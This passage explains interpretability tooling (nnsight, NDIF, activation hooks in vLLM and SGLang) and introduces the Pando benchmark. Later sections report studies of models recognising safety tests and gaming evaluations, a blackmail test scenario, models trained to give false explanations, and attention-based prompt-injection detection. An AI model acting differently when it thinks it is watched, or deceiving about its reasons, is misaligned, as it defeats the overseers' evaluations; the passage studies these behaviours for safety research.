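nnsight built this graph through deferred execution. Python normally runs each line as it reaches it, but lines inside an nnsight `trace` block did not run at once. A reference to an activation returned a placeholder, called a proxy, and each operation on a proxy added a node to the graph. At the end of the block, nnsight either ran the finished graph on the local model or converted it to JSON, a text format, and sent it to NDIF.

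The laptop doesn't need the model's weights for this. nnsight uses the model's configuration file to create an empty copy, which has the name and shape of every part but no weight values. It can also pass "fake tensors", arrays with a shape but no contents, through the experiment to find mismatched shapes before the real run. During the run, it deletes each value once no later operation uses it, so researchers have to call `.save()` on everything they want back.

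### Turning "truth" into "lie"

In the main example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B receives the prompt "The truth is the", which it would normally continue with "truth". The experiment changes three neurons:

```python
mlp = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

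`layers[16]` is the seventeenth of the model's 32 layers. `down_proj` is the last matrix of that layer's MLP, and its inputs are the activations of 14,336 neurons for each token. The third line sets three of these activations to 10 at the last token of the prompt. The fourth line saves the model's output, including the logits, which are now highest for the token " lie".

The effect on the residual stream is easy to write down. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ the vector that `down_proj` multiplies by it, the MLP adds $\sum_i a_i w_i$ to the stream. The intervention changes this sum by

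$$\Delta = \sum_{i \in \{394,\,5490,\,8929\}} (10 - a_i)\,w_i$$

It is therefore a form of steering, with a vector made from the outputs of three neurons.

The result shows that this change is enough to alter the answer to this prompt, but it is weak evidence that the three neurons represent truth or falsehood. The paper doesn't give their normal activations, so 10 may be far outside their usual range, and it doesn't compare them with three random neurons set to 10. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use the example to explain the software. A claim about the neurons would need those controls and many more prompts.

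A second example is closer to the patching experiment with France and Italy. The two prompts are "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". The code copies the output of layer 5 at the last token of "Colosseum" to the last token of "Louvre", and the model's answer for the Louvre changes from Paris to Rome.

### How several users share one model

NDIF keeps a queue of requests for each model. It splits a very large model such as Llama 3.1 405B across many GPUs, each of which holds a slice of the weights and receives the whole intervention graph. When an experiment needs an activation that is split across GPUs, they assemble it, run the researcher's operations on it and split it again. The researcher can therefore write the same code for a model with 405 billion weights as for one with 8 billion.

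In the 2025 design, users took turns running experiments on a model that stayed in memory between requests, so they didn't have to wait for the weights to reload. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues planned to combine several users' prompts in a single forward pass, with each experiment limited to its own prompts. They also simulated up to 100 simultaneous users of Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU, and the median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, as expected for a queue.

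Researchers can share one hosted model only if no user can change it for the others. NDIF blocked direct access to the weights and ran only operations from an approved list. Garcon, the internal Anthropic tool that influenced TransformerLens, allows arbitrary code, so each researcher needs a separate copy of the model.

Users of NDIF can still imitate a change to the weights. Suppose a researcher wants to know what would happen if a matrix $W$ became $W + D$. For an input $x$, the new output would be

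$$x(W + D) = xW + xD$$

The researcher can leave $W$ unchanged and use a setter to add $xD$ to the layer's output. LoRA fine-tuning works this way, with the product of two small trained matrices, $A$ and $B$, as $D$. The paper includes code that trains a similar addition to the last MLP of Llama 3.1 70B, so that the model answers "Paris" to a blank prompt. The laptop sends the whole training loop to the server as one request, called a session, and receives only the results.

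### How current versions run an experiment

nnsight no longer records proxies. On 20 June NDIF (2025) pre-released version 0.5, which runs ordinary Python code on real activations. The edition of NDIF's *nnsight* for version 0.6.2 explains the method. The library captures the code inside the `trace` block and runs it in a separate thread, a sequence of instructions that can pause while another continues. When the code asks for a layer's output, its thread waits until the model reaches that layer. A PyTorch hook then hands over the actual array, the code reads or changes it, and the model continues.

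Researchers can now use an activation's value in an ordinary `if` statement, for example to intervene only when a neuron is above 5. They couldn't do this with a proxy, which had no value to test until the graph ran. But they now have to write their code in the order in which the model computes. Code that reads layer 5 and then layer 2 produces an error, because layer 2 has already finished. This also enforces the old rule against loops, because code that has read layer 20 can no longer change layer 5.

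The same method lets the researcher read or change activations at every step as a model generates a longer reply, so the saved values are the ones that produced the text. TransformerLens doesn't guarantee this.

Updates to the library can break older code without an error message. In the instructions for 0.6.2, a GPT-2 layer returns several items, and `.output[0]` selects the residual vectors for all prompts. According to NDIF's *nnsight*, as of version 0.8.4 (23 November 2026), the layer returns the residual vectors directly. With a batch of ten prompts, `.output[0]` now selects only the first, so old code that sets `.output[0][:]` to zero would ablate one prompt and leave nine untouched. Researchers can avoid this by recording the library version with their results and printing the shape of an activation before they change it.

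### What nnsight can wrap and what NDIF hosts

nnsight itself works with any PyTorch module on the researcher's own hardware, from a network with two layers to an image generator. It has ready-made wrappers for Hugging Face's language models, for image-generation models and for vLLM, a faster serving engine. Any checkpoint that a researcher can load in PyTorch will do, including one from the middle of training.

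nnsight runs the model's original code, so unlike TransformerLens, it doesn't need an adapter for each architecture. It also keeps each model's original module names, so researchers have to rewrite parts of their code when they change models. For example, the layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama. To reach a value inside a module, such as an intermediate step of attention, researchers can use `.source`, which attaches hooks to the individual operations in the module's code.

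NDIF hosts far fewer models than nnsight can wrap, and the list has changed several times.

| Date | Models | Availability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Pilot programme, by application |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek R1 8B and 70B | Open to researchers through the API |
| April 2026 | Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J-6B and FLUX.1-Schnell | Shown as examples of remote access, with deployment on demand |
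| June 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | "Hot" |
| June 2026 | Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 (671B) | "Warm" |

NDIF announced the pilot for Llama 3.1 405B. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists the April 2026 models, and its *Cracking open AI's black box* lists the June 2026 models. DeepSeek made the 8B and 70B versions of R1 by training Llama models on answers from the 671B original, so a finding about the smaller versions may not hold for the original.

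NDIF's home page doesn't define "hot" and "warm". Usually, a hot model stays in GPU memory, while a warm one is stored nearby and loads when someone requests it. The hardware is consistent with this reading. NDIF's largest machine has eight H200 GPUs with about 1,130 GB of memory in total. Llama 3.1 405B would leave about 320 GB free, too little for DeepSeek R1, which needs 671 GB even at one byte per weight.

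The three Llama checkpoints in the June list are base models, which Meta trained to continue text but not to act as assistants, so they would be a poor choice for studying why assistants refuse requests. Researchers who need another checkpoint can try deployment on demand, which is intended to let users run any model from Hugging Face remotely. NDIF recruited testers for it in September 2025, under the name "hot-swapping", and specifically invited people who study training checkpoints.

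### Accounts and permitted code

Remote access is free but requires an API key. NDIF's *The Fabric* says that only researchers and educational users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator can use the publicly funded hardware. NDIF's *Get Started*, however, calls the hosted models "open for public use", while *Remote Execution*, the manual for lmprobe, a library that can train probes through NDIF, warns that only users based in the US have access. Researchers elsewhere should confirm with NDIF that they are eligible before planning a study around it.

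The rules on code have changed along with the execution method. The 2025 design could check each node of a graph against a list of approved operations. Current versions run Python code, which can do much more, and by January 2026 NDIF had a whitelist of Python modules for remote experiments. A researcher who needs a package outside the whitelist can save the activations and do that part of the analysis locally.

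People who don't write code can use Workbench, a browser interface to NDIF that entered public beta in October 2025.

### Speed compared with a cluster and Petals

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with the conventional method of reserving a machine in a computing cluster and loading the model there. The task was activation patching on 32 sentences from a standard dataset, in which the model has to work out which of two people received something. The table gives the average times in seconds. The last column, calculated from the other four, gives the number of patching runs above which the cluster takes less total time.

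| Model | Cluster: load model | Cluster: one run | NDIF: set up | NDIF: one run | Equal after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 4 runs |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 | 27 runs |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 8 runs |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 | 114 runs |

The paper concludes that remote execution improves the runtime for models with 3 billion weights or more, but this is true only if the runtime includes loading the model. Each individual run was slower on NDIF at every size tested, usually by 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, mostly because of communication with the server. NDIF therefore helps most when someone needs only a few runs of a large model. Someone who patches every layer and position of Llama 3.1 70B in separate requests could easily pass 114 runs, although a session can combine many of them in one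 request.

These times exclude waiting, which can matter more than any of the numbers in the table. Cluster users may wait a long time for a machine, and NDIF users wait in a queue. The comparison is irrelevant to researchers who don't have access to a cluster.

On the cluster, nnsight was about as fast as other libraries. Patching Llama 3.1 8B took 0.335 seconds with nnsight and 0.332 with TransformerLens. Loading the model took 6.0 seconds with nnsight and 20.6 with TransformerLens, probably because TransformerLens converted the weights to its own format. The tests predate TransformerLens 3.0, which no longer converts the weights by default.

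Petals instead spreads a model's layers over volunteers' computers, which pass the residual vectors from one to the next. To change an activation, a user's machine receives the vectors for a layer, edits them and sends them back. NDIF runs the edit on the machines that host the model, so it can send back just the result, such as a logit difference.

The difference is large because activations are much bigger than text. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the residual vectors at one layer of Llama 3.1 405B contain about 16 million numbers, or 33 MB at two bytes each. All 126 layers produce about 4.1 GB. Transferring that much data at 60 MB per second, the network speed in the comparison with Petals, would take more than a minute, while a logit difference is only a few bytes.

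When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran NDIF and Petals on a single-GPU server, the two were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was significantly faster at patching. The paper plots these times but doesn't give exact figures. The test used a private copy of Petals on one machine, so it didn't measure the delays of a real volunteer network.

### White-box access without the weights

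NDIF is an API that lets users read and replace a model's activations and calculate gradients without holding its weights. In the terms of Casper and colleagues, this is de facto white-box access. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes it as probing a large model "without taking custody of the weights". Commercial APIs could also expose model internals, but their operators chose to return only text.

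Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer the same kind of access to closed models and still keep the weights secret. This would take more than hiding the weight file. Suppose a user can read the inputs and outputs of one matrix multiplication in the model. With $d$ independent input vectors as the rows of a square matrix $X$, and the corresponding outputs as the rows of $Y$,

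$$Y = XW \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = X^{-1}Y$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, many of these matrices take vectors of 4,096 numbers, so activations from a few thousand tokens of text could reveal a whole matrix, apart from rounding errors. A company that keeps its weights private would have to limit which activations leave its servers, or how many. NDIF doesn't have this problem with Llama because anyone can download the model's weights.

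Remote access to internals also helps with the mismatch between hosted endpoints and downloaded copies. On NDIF, a researcher can collect a model's answers and activations from the same loaded copy, so both come from the same weights at the same precision. That copy may still differ from the published checkpoint. A researcher can check an 8B model by comparing a few activations with those of a local copy, but researchers usually run a 405B model on NDIF because they have no local copy to compare.

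### Dependence on the host

Researchers who use NDIF don't control whether it replaces a model, changes its software or runs out of funding. Such changes do limited harm to studies of open models, because another group with enough GPUs could repeat the experiments elsewhere. The largest models on the June 2026 list include Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, and DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, so findings about them may not apply to newer models.

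Errors are also harder to find. The code runs on another machine, inside a thread that nnsight created from captured text, so a researcher can't step through it with a normal debugger. By January 2026, nnsight's documentation had a chapter on how the library reconstructs error messages and line numbers for the original code. A mistake that raises no error, such as patching the wrong token, is no easier to notice remotely than locally, and each attempt to find it may require another wait in the queue.

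The best precaution is to develop the experiment on a small local model and add `remote=True` only once it works. A model from the same family is best because its modules have the same names. An experiment meant for Llama 3.1 405B could start on the 8B version, but the layer numbers would need adjusting because the 8B model has 32 layers and the 405B model has 126. Even then, memory problems and problems caused by differences between the local and remote software can go unnoticed until the experiment runs on the server.

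Groups with enough hardware can install NDIF's free server software. They can then choose the checkpoints and who may use them, but they have to keep the GPUs running themselves.

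## Hooks inside serving engines: vLLM, SGLang and trillion-parameter models

Groups with enough GPUs to run the largest open-weight models usually do so with a serving engine, software that answers many requests at once as fast as the hardware allows. vLLM and SGLang are two of the leading open-source engines. Engineers at UK AISI estimate that Hugging Face's Transformers library is about ten times slower than vLLM.

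Serving engines return text, so researchers often generated a model's replies in vLLM and then loaded the same model in Transformers to read its activations. This takes time, and Schmitt-Ulms warns in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that small mismatches between the two programs' hidden states (in this literature, usually the residual vectors between layers) can cause bugs. Several newer tools read activations inside the engine instead, so the text and the activations come from the same copy of the model.

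### Finding the right token in a mixed batch

A serving engine handles each request in two phases. In the prefill phase, it processes the prompt's tokens in parallel. (This is unrelated to response prefilling.) In the decode phase, it generates the reply one token at a time. It stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in a memory area called the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

In an ordinary research script, activations form an array of prompts × tokens × width, and `activation[2, 4]` holds the activations for the fifth token of the third prompt. Serving engines instead join all the tokens in a batch into one long list. With continuous batching, they assemble a new batch for every forward pass from whatever requests are in progress. They also split long prompts into chunks, so the activations for one document can arrive over several passes.

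Suppose a pass includes three requests. A is a new prompt of five tokens. B is in the decode phase and contributes one token. C is a long prompt, of which the engine has already processed 512 tokens and now takes the next four. The activations at one layer are then an array with ten rows:

| Rows | Request | Positions within the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–4 | A | 0–4 |
| 5 | B | 37 |
| 6–9 | C | 512–515 |

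vLLM keeps a list of the boundaries between requests, here 0, 5, 6 and 10, and a list of the requests in the same order. Row 7 lies between the boundaries 6 and 10, so it belongs to C. If $r$ is the row, $s$ the first row of its request and $n$ the number of that request's tokens from earlier passes, the token's position is

$$p = (r - s) + n = (7 - 6) + 512 = 513$$

UK AISI's plugin vLLM-Lens uses these two lists to decide which rows to save or steer for each request, according to *vLLM-lens*, the project's description of version 1.1.0. The plugin also discards some activations at the end of a reply, because vLLM's scheduler often computes a few more tokens than it needs before stopping.

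A mistake in this bookkeeping gives the researcher a vector of the right shape from the wrong prompt, with no error message. One way to catch this is to send a prompt alone, send it again among many others, and check that the two sets of activations agree apart from rounding.

### Weights divided among GPUs

The largest models don't fit on one GPU. With tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every large matrix. Suppose two GPUs share an MLP. The first holds half of the neurons, with activations $a_1$, and the corresponding rows $W_1$ of the output matrix. The second holds $a_2$ and $W_2$. The MLP's output is

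$$aW = a_1W_1 + a_2W_2$$

If the two terms are $(3, -1)$ and $(-2, 4)$, the output is $(1, 3)$, but neither GPU has it until they exchange their terms and add them. A hook that runs before this exchange would return only one term, which looks like any other activation. After the exchange and addition, both GPUs hold the complete vector.

vLLM-Lens therefore saves the residual stream from one GPU in each group but applies steering on all of them. If it steered on only one, the copies would no longer match. Steering before the addition would cause a different error: on eight GPUs, the total would contain the steering vector eight times.

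Pipeline parallelism instead gives each GPU or group of GPUs its own layers, often on separate machines. A tool then has to collect each layer's activations from the machine that computed them.

### Recorded graphs

Normally the CPU runs the model's Python code and sends the GPU a command to start each operation. Sending thousands of these commands for every token takes time, so serving engines record them once, as a CUDA graph, and replay the graph. A replay repeats the same GPU operations with the same array sizes and memory addresses, without running the model's Python code. An ordinary PyTorch hook is Python code, so it would run during the recording but not during the replays. The same problem affects any rule written as a Python `if` statement, such as "save this vector if neuron 7 is above 5".

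The simplest solution is to switch off the graphs and run in "eager" mode, which is slow. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) measured how much steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B slowed generation. Compared with vLLM without steering, the average time between tokens rose by 154% with nnsight, 443% with TransformerLens and 1.2% with their own system, OrigaMI.

OrigaMI turns the researcher's hooks into GPU operations and records them as part of the graph. To steer only some of the requests in a batch, it keeps a table with one bit for each combination of request and hook. For a simple steering vector $v$, each row of the residual stream becomes

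$$x' = x + bv$$

where $b$ is 1 if the request asked for steering and 0 if it did not. The recorded operations are the same in every replay, and only the numbers in the table change. Without steering, OrigaMI's replies matched vLLM's token for token.

Merely reading an activation can slightly change the output. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* using DMI-Lib, a library that copies activations to a separate GPU buffer and moves them to main memory in the background. In vLLM, with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, hooks on the residual stream and the MLP left the output bit-for-bit identical. Hooks on the attention queries and keys changed it at 16-bit precision but not at 32-bit.

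The difference comes from fusion, in which the software combines several operations into one and keeps the intermediate values at higher precision. A hook between these operations forces the GPU to write the values to memory, which rounds them to 16 bits. The rounding has a tiny effect, but it can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Yu and colleagues report that copying activations with DMI-Lib adds 0.4% to 6.8% overhead when a model works through a fixed set of prompts, and about 6% on average when users send requests at a moderate rate.

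### Attention patterns that never reach memory

Attention weights are harder to read than other activations because fast engines never store them in the GPU's main memory, so no hook can return the full pattern. For 16,000 tokens, one head's pattern has 256 million entries. By default, vLLM and SGLang use routines like FlashAttention, which avoid storing it by processing the keys in blocks, adding each block's contribution to the output and discarding the scores.

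A tool can save the queries and keys and recompute the attention pattern. Blum and colleagues instead modified the attention routine to export only the weights above a threshold $\tau$. A token's final weight isn't known until the routine has processed the last block of keys, because the softmax divides by a total over all the keys. But the running total can only grow, so a token's provisional share can only fall. The routine therefore keeps every token whose provisional share exceeds $\tau$, then removes those whose final weight is below it.

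Each row of attention weights adds up to one, so at most $1/\tau$ of them can exceed $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.01$, that is at most 100 entries per row, or 1.6 million for a head with 16,000 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, exporting these weights increased the time between tokens by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recalculating the scores. However, if a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, each gets a weight of 0.001, so the threshold excludes them all and the exported list for that row is empty.

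### Four ways to read activations in vLLM

vLLM-Lens covers only the residual stream. A researcher names the layers to save, or supplies a steering vector with its strength, layers and token positions. Each request carries its own instructions, so a single batch can include one prompt with a probe, another with steering and a third with neither. The plugin works with Inspect, UK AISI's software for running evaluations, so a probe can score a model's answers during an evaluation. It also supports activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about an activation inserted into their own residual stream.

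Steering can replace activation patching here, but only for whole residual vectors. Let $x$ be the vector in the corrupted run and $c$ the vector at the same place in the clean run. A researcher can read both, then run the corrupted prompt again and add $c - x$ at that place, which gives $x + (c - x) = c$. The option that rescales steering vectors has to be off. In the earlier example with France and Italy, this could show that the country's identity is still at its own position halfway through the model. To find which attention head moves it later, a researcher would have to add hooks to the plugin's source code.

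vLLM has had its own extraction feature since version 0.18.0. It grew out of speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so vLLM could already pass these from one model to the other. As Schmitt-Ulms explains, the extraction feature sets up a dummy draft model that makes no real guesses. It puts the hidden states it receives into its own part of the KV cache, and another component writes them to disk. vLLM manages this memory in the usual way, so features such as chunked prompts continue to work.

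The user chooses the layers when starting the server and can't change the activations. vLLM saves them only for the prompt. To get the activations for a reply, a researcher can send the prompt and the finished reply together as a new prompt and request one more token. These activations may differ slightly from the ones that produced the reply because of rounding.

IBM's vLLM Hook can also read attention. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of 4 November 2026. That version has three main components: one saves hidden states, one saves queries and keys, and one steers hidden states. All three run inside CUDA graphs by default. Researchers can add their own PyTorch hooks, but only in eager mode.

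One of vLLM Hook's examples uses attention to detect prompt injection, an attack in which text the model reads contains instructions meant to override the user's. The tool saves queries and keys for 41 heads of Granite 3.1 8B, an IBM model, and calculates how much those heads attend to the original instruction. A low score suggests an attack. Reading queries and keys changed the output in Yu and colleagues' test. That test used their own library, but vLLM Hook users can check for the same effect by comparing log-probabilities with and without capture.

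nnsight's vLLM backend gives the most freedom. Researchers write ordinary Python code, as they do elsewhere in nnsight, and can read or change the inputs and outputs of the modules in vLLM's version of a model. When UK AISI compared the tools in 2026, nnsight 0.6.3 worked with only one version of vLLM, 0.15.1, which excluded the newest models, and it lacked pipeline parallelism. nnsight had reached version 0.8.4 by 23 November, so these limits may no longer apply.

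| Tool and version | Can read | Can change | Parallelism | Models in published tests or examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM-Lens 1.1.0 | Residual stream, for prompts and replies | Residual stream | Tensor, pipeline, expert and data, on several machines | OPT-30B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-120B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 |
| vLLM's own extraction, 0.18.0 | Hidden states, for prompts only | Nothing | Tensor and data, on one machine | Qwen3-8B |
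| vLLM Hook v1 | Hidden states, queries and keys | Hidden states | Tensor | Granite 3.1 8B |
| nnsight 0.6.3 with vLLM | Inputs and outputs of modules | Inputs and outputs of modules | Tensor | OPT-30B |

Data parallelism runs several copies of a model side by side, and expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. Unlike TransformerLens, which has adapters for a fixed list of models, none of these tools is limited to such a list. In practice, the model must run on the installed version of vLLM and have layers that the tool can find.

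### Speed

UK AISI's developers compared vLLM-Lens with other tools on one GPU. They used OPT-30B, an older Meta model, to generate 1,000 replies to prompts from Alpaca, a standard instruction dataset. Each tool had to save the residual stream at one layer for every token. For tools without automatic batching, the developers started with batches of 512 prompts and halved the batch size until the job fitted in memory.

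vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Transformers, 10.6 times faster than nnsight 0.6.3 with vLLM and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. A job that took vLLM-Lens ten minutes would therefore take Transformers 81 minutes and TransformerLens about seven and a half hours. vLLM-Lens was about 20% slower than vLLM without any extraction.

The developers ran this test on their own tool, on the same cluster they had used to optimise it, which they say may have biased the results. Oddly, nnsight with a fast engine was also slower than plain Transformers. The developers attribute this mostly to problems that an unreleased nnsight update addressed. In a provisional test, the updated version matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. The factor of 10.6 is therefore a poor guide to current versions of nnsight.

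In *vLLM.hook*, a set of conference slides, Ko and Chen (2026) report a similar gap between vLLM and Transformers. Steering the small model Phi-3 mini took about 25.1 seconds in Transformers and 2.7 seconds with vLLM Hook, almost exactly as long as vLLM took without steering. This was also a test by a tool's own developers, as was IBM's comparison of an earlier version of vLLM Hook with vLLM's own extraction. IBM's *vLLM.hook* reports that the two gave numerically equivalent hidden states for all tokens, and that vLLM Hook was much faster when a researcher needed only the last token of each prompt.

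For larger models, the vLLM-Lens developers timed an evaluation of three lie-detection probes on 371 samples from a role-playing dataset. They used machines with four H100 GPUs each. The last column gives the running time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

| Model | Weights (billions) | GPUs | Time (min:s) | GPU-minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1:58 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 120 | 4 | 1:56 | 8 |
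| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 | 54 |
| GLM-5 (8-bit) | 745 | 20 | 5:43 | 114 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 | 71 |

The evaluation took just over twice as long on Kimi K2.5 as on Gemma 3 27B but used 18 times as much GPU time. That is still only 71 GPU-minutes, so a group with access to such machines can repeat the experiment many times a day. The developers couldn't produce comparable figures for nnsight, which ran out of memory on several machines even with small models and moderate numbers of samples.

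Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need more compute and memory than simple probes because they are large networks. In tests on four models, Blum and colleagues found that an SAE on one layer increased the time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, and SAEs on five layers by 13.5% to 42.8%. On Llama 3.1 70B, a set of SAEs took up 11.5 GB on each GPU. This left less room for the KV cache, so the engine could process about 35 requests at once instead of 50.

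### Storage, and a harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking

The size of a set of saved activations, in bytes, is

$$\text{tokens} \times \text{layers} \times \text{width} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

Schmitt-Ulms gives the example of Qwen3-8B, which has a width of 4,096. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the activations from four layers, at two bytes per number, take up $8{,}192 \times 4 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \approx 268$ million bytes, or 268 MB. Arrays of this size are impractical to send in a reply, so vLLM writes the activations to a file and returns only the file's location.

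A probe needs activations from perhaps a few thousand examples, often from only one token in each, while training an SAE for a very large model takes billions of tokens. The interpretability company Goodfire trained such an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The figures are Goodfire's own, from *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*.

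Goodfire saved the activations of one layer for 3 billion tokens, about half as many as in the English Wikipedia. After compression they took up about 33 TB, or 11,000 bytes per token. A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines needed

$$\frac{3 \times 10^9}{10 \times 14{,}000} \approx 21{,}400 \text{ seconds}$$

or about six hours. At 100 tokens per second, which the company uses as an example of a naive approach, the same job would take almost a year.

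The engineers simplified the task in two ways. They generated or collected all the text first, then ran it through the model as prompts. This let them skip the slow decode phase, so they could do without CUDA graphs, which mainly speed up decoding. They also read the residual stream just after the eight GPUs had summed their results for the layer, so they got complete vectors without extra code to assemble them.

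The main difficulty was getting the data off the GPUs, because writing each activation straight to disk would stall the model. Copying within GPU memory is fast, so Goodfire modified SGLang to copy each activation to a reserved area there and continue with the next step. One background process moved the copies to the computer's main memory. Another separated the mixed batches into individual documents, worked out each token's position, and compressed and stored the results.

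The company then trained an SAE on the activations and used its features to steer the model's reasoning as the model generated it. The examples in its account show that steering works on a model of this size, but they are much weaker evidence that the features accurately describe what the model computes. Showing that would require figures for the SAE's reconstruction error and for the effect of steering with unrelated vectors.

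Researchers at this scale have to decide in advance what to save. Saving ten layers in this harvest would have taken 330 TB at the same rate of compression. If researchers later suspect that the important computation happens at a different layer, they have to run all 3 billion tokens again.

### What larger models show

The best reason to accept these drawbacks is that some behaviour may appear only in very large models. Read and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI looked for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and evaluation gaming, a change in its behaviour because of that recognition. They used scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems safe. They found signs of evaluation gaming in GLM-5 and evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5, but did not find the same phenomenon in smaller models.

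This doesn't establish that size was the cause, because GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 also differ from many smaller open models in developer and training. A clean test would compare several sizes of one model family trained on the same data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found the ability grew with size across open-weight families.

Other results suggest that evaluation awareness depends on the test as well as the model. The Singapore laboratory Neo Research ran a version of Anthropic's misalignment test, in which a fictional scenario threatens the model's goals or continued operation. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on Neo Research's measure of evaluation awareness and GLM 5.1 scored 39%. But *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open-weight models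 it surveyed on similar scenarios almost never mentioned being in a test. The plausibility of the task affected the results, and removing instructions to reflect from the system prompt eliminated the awareness even in capable models.

If a model writes "this looks like a test" in its reasoning, a researcher can catch it by reading the text. Hooks become useful if a model recognises a test without writing so. A researcher can train a probe to separate activations on test prompts from those on ordinary prompts, then apply it to cases where the reasoning doesn't mention a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* repeats Devbunova's (2026) warning that such a probe may respond to the format of the prompt. If all the test prompts are multiple-choice questions and all the ordinary ones are conversations, a probe that detects multiple-choice questions will score perfectly.

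Steering can test whether a model's recognition that it is being evaluated affects its behaviour. A team at UK AISI used GLM-5 to repeat an Anthropic experiment, applying vectors meant to suppress evaluation awareness in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news article credited to Smith, reports that control vectors changed the blackmail rate just as much. The team made these from pairs of texts about unrelated matters, such as where to put a book. If the article is accurate, a change in the blackmail rate after steering is not enough to show that evaluation awareness caused the original behaviour.

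### What researchers give up

Tools limited to the residual stream still support many published methods. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 methods that read or change activations while a model runs and grouped them under ten representative examples. Seven of the ten work on activations just after the MLP. The other three need attention queries, keys and values, attention weights, or the router scores of a mixture-of-experts model. The survey covered methods that could be useful in a deployed system, so it is weak evidence about research that traces a behaviour through individual heads and neurons.

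That kind of research is harder to do in a serving engine. Computing gradients is a further obstacle, because engines are built to run models forwards. Ko and Chen list backpropagation to internal states among the operations for which vLLM has little or no efficient support. A researcher therefore can't easily use gradients to shortlist components before testing them one by one.

Researchers would normally find the mechanism in a smaller model with TransformerLens and then check the result in the large one. This works only for behaviour that both models share, so it fails for evaluation gaming if the smaller model doesn't game evaluations. For now, researchers can detect such behaviour in a trillion-parameter model and try to change it, but explaining it component by component requires finer hooks, such as those in nnsight or a modified engine.

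Numerical precision adds another uncertainty. Kimi K2.5 would need about 2,000 GB at two bytes per weight, but 16 H100s have only 1,280 GB, so the model in the vLLM-Lens timings must have used fewer bytes per weight. GLM-5 ran in an 8-bit version. If a developer publishes a model in quantised form, the quantised weights are the ones to explain. If a researcher or host quantises the model afterwards, its activations differ slightly from those of the original, and some tokens may go to different experts.

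A probe trained on the 16-bit version may still work on the 8-bit one, but researchers have to test this. It is safer to collect the replies, train the probe and run the interventions on the same quantised copy.

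## Pando: a test of whether internal evidence adds to questioning

Researchers need time and hardware to use hooks, hosted models and modified serving engines. That effort is justified only if activations and gradients reveal something that questioning the model would not. For example, an auditor might use a sparse autoencoder to discover that a model recommends a car because it is second-hand, but the tool adds nothing if the model would have given the same reason when asked.

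An apparent gain from a white-box tool may be information that black-box questioning could also have drawn out. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. Its benchmark, released in April 2026, compares tools with questioning on models that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all.

### Planted rules and trained explanations

Researchers need to know the right answer to score a tool, so Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned small models to follow known decision trees, which reach a yes-or-no decision through a series of tests. A tree of depth 1 makes one test, such as whether a car is used. A tree of depth 2 might check the car's condition and then its price, with different price limits for new and used cars.

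Each model receives a ten-field description of a car to buy, a film to watch or a request that may violate a safety policy. Five fields have two possible values, such as new or used, and five are numbers. A tree of depth $d$ depends on exactly $d$ of these fields.

All the models started as Gemma-2-2B-instruct, an open model from Google with about 2 billion weights. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 models, 20 for each combination of three scenarios, four depths and three types of explanation. They kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of validation inputs. The training data used about 1,000 sentence templates and the test used a new one, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising the wording.

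A third of the models learned to give only the answer, a third learned to add the true reason, and a third learned to add a false reason taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one.

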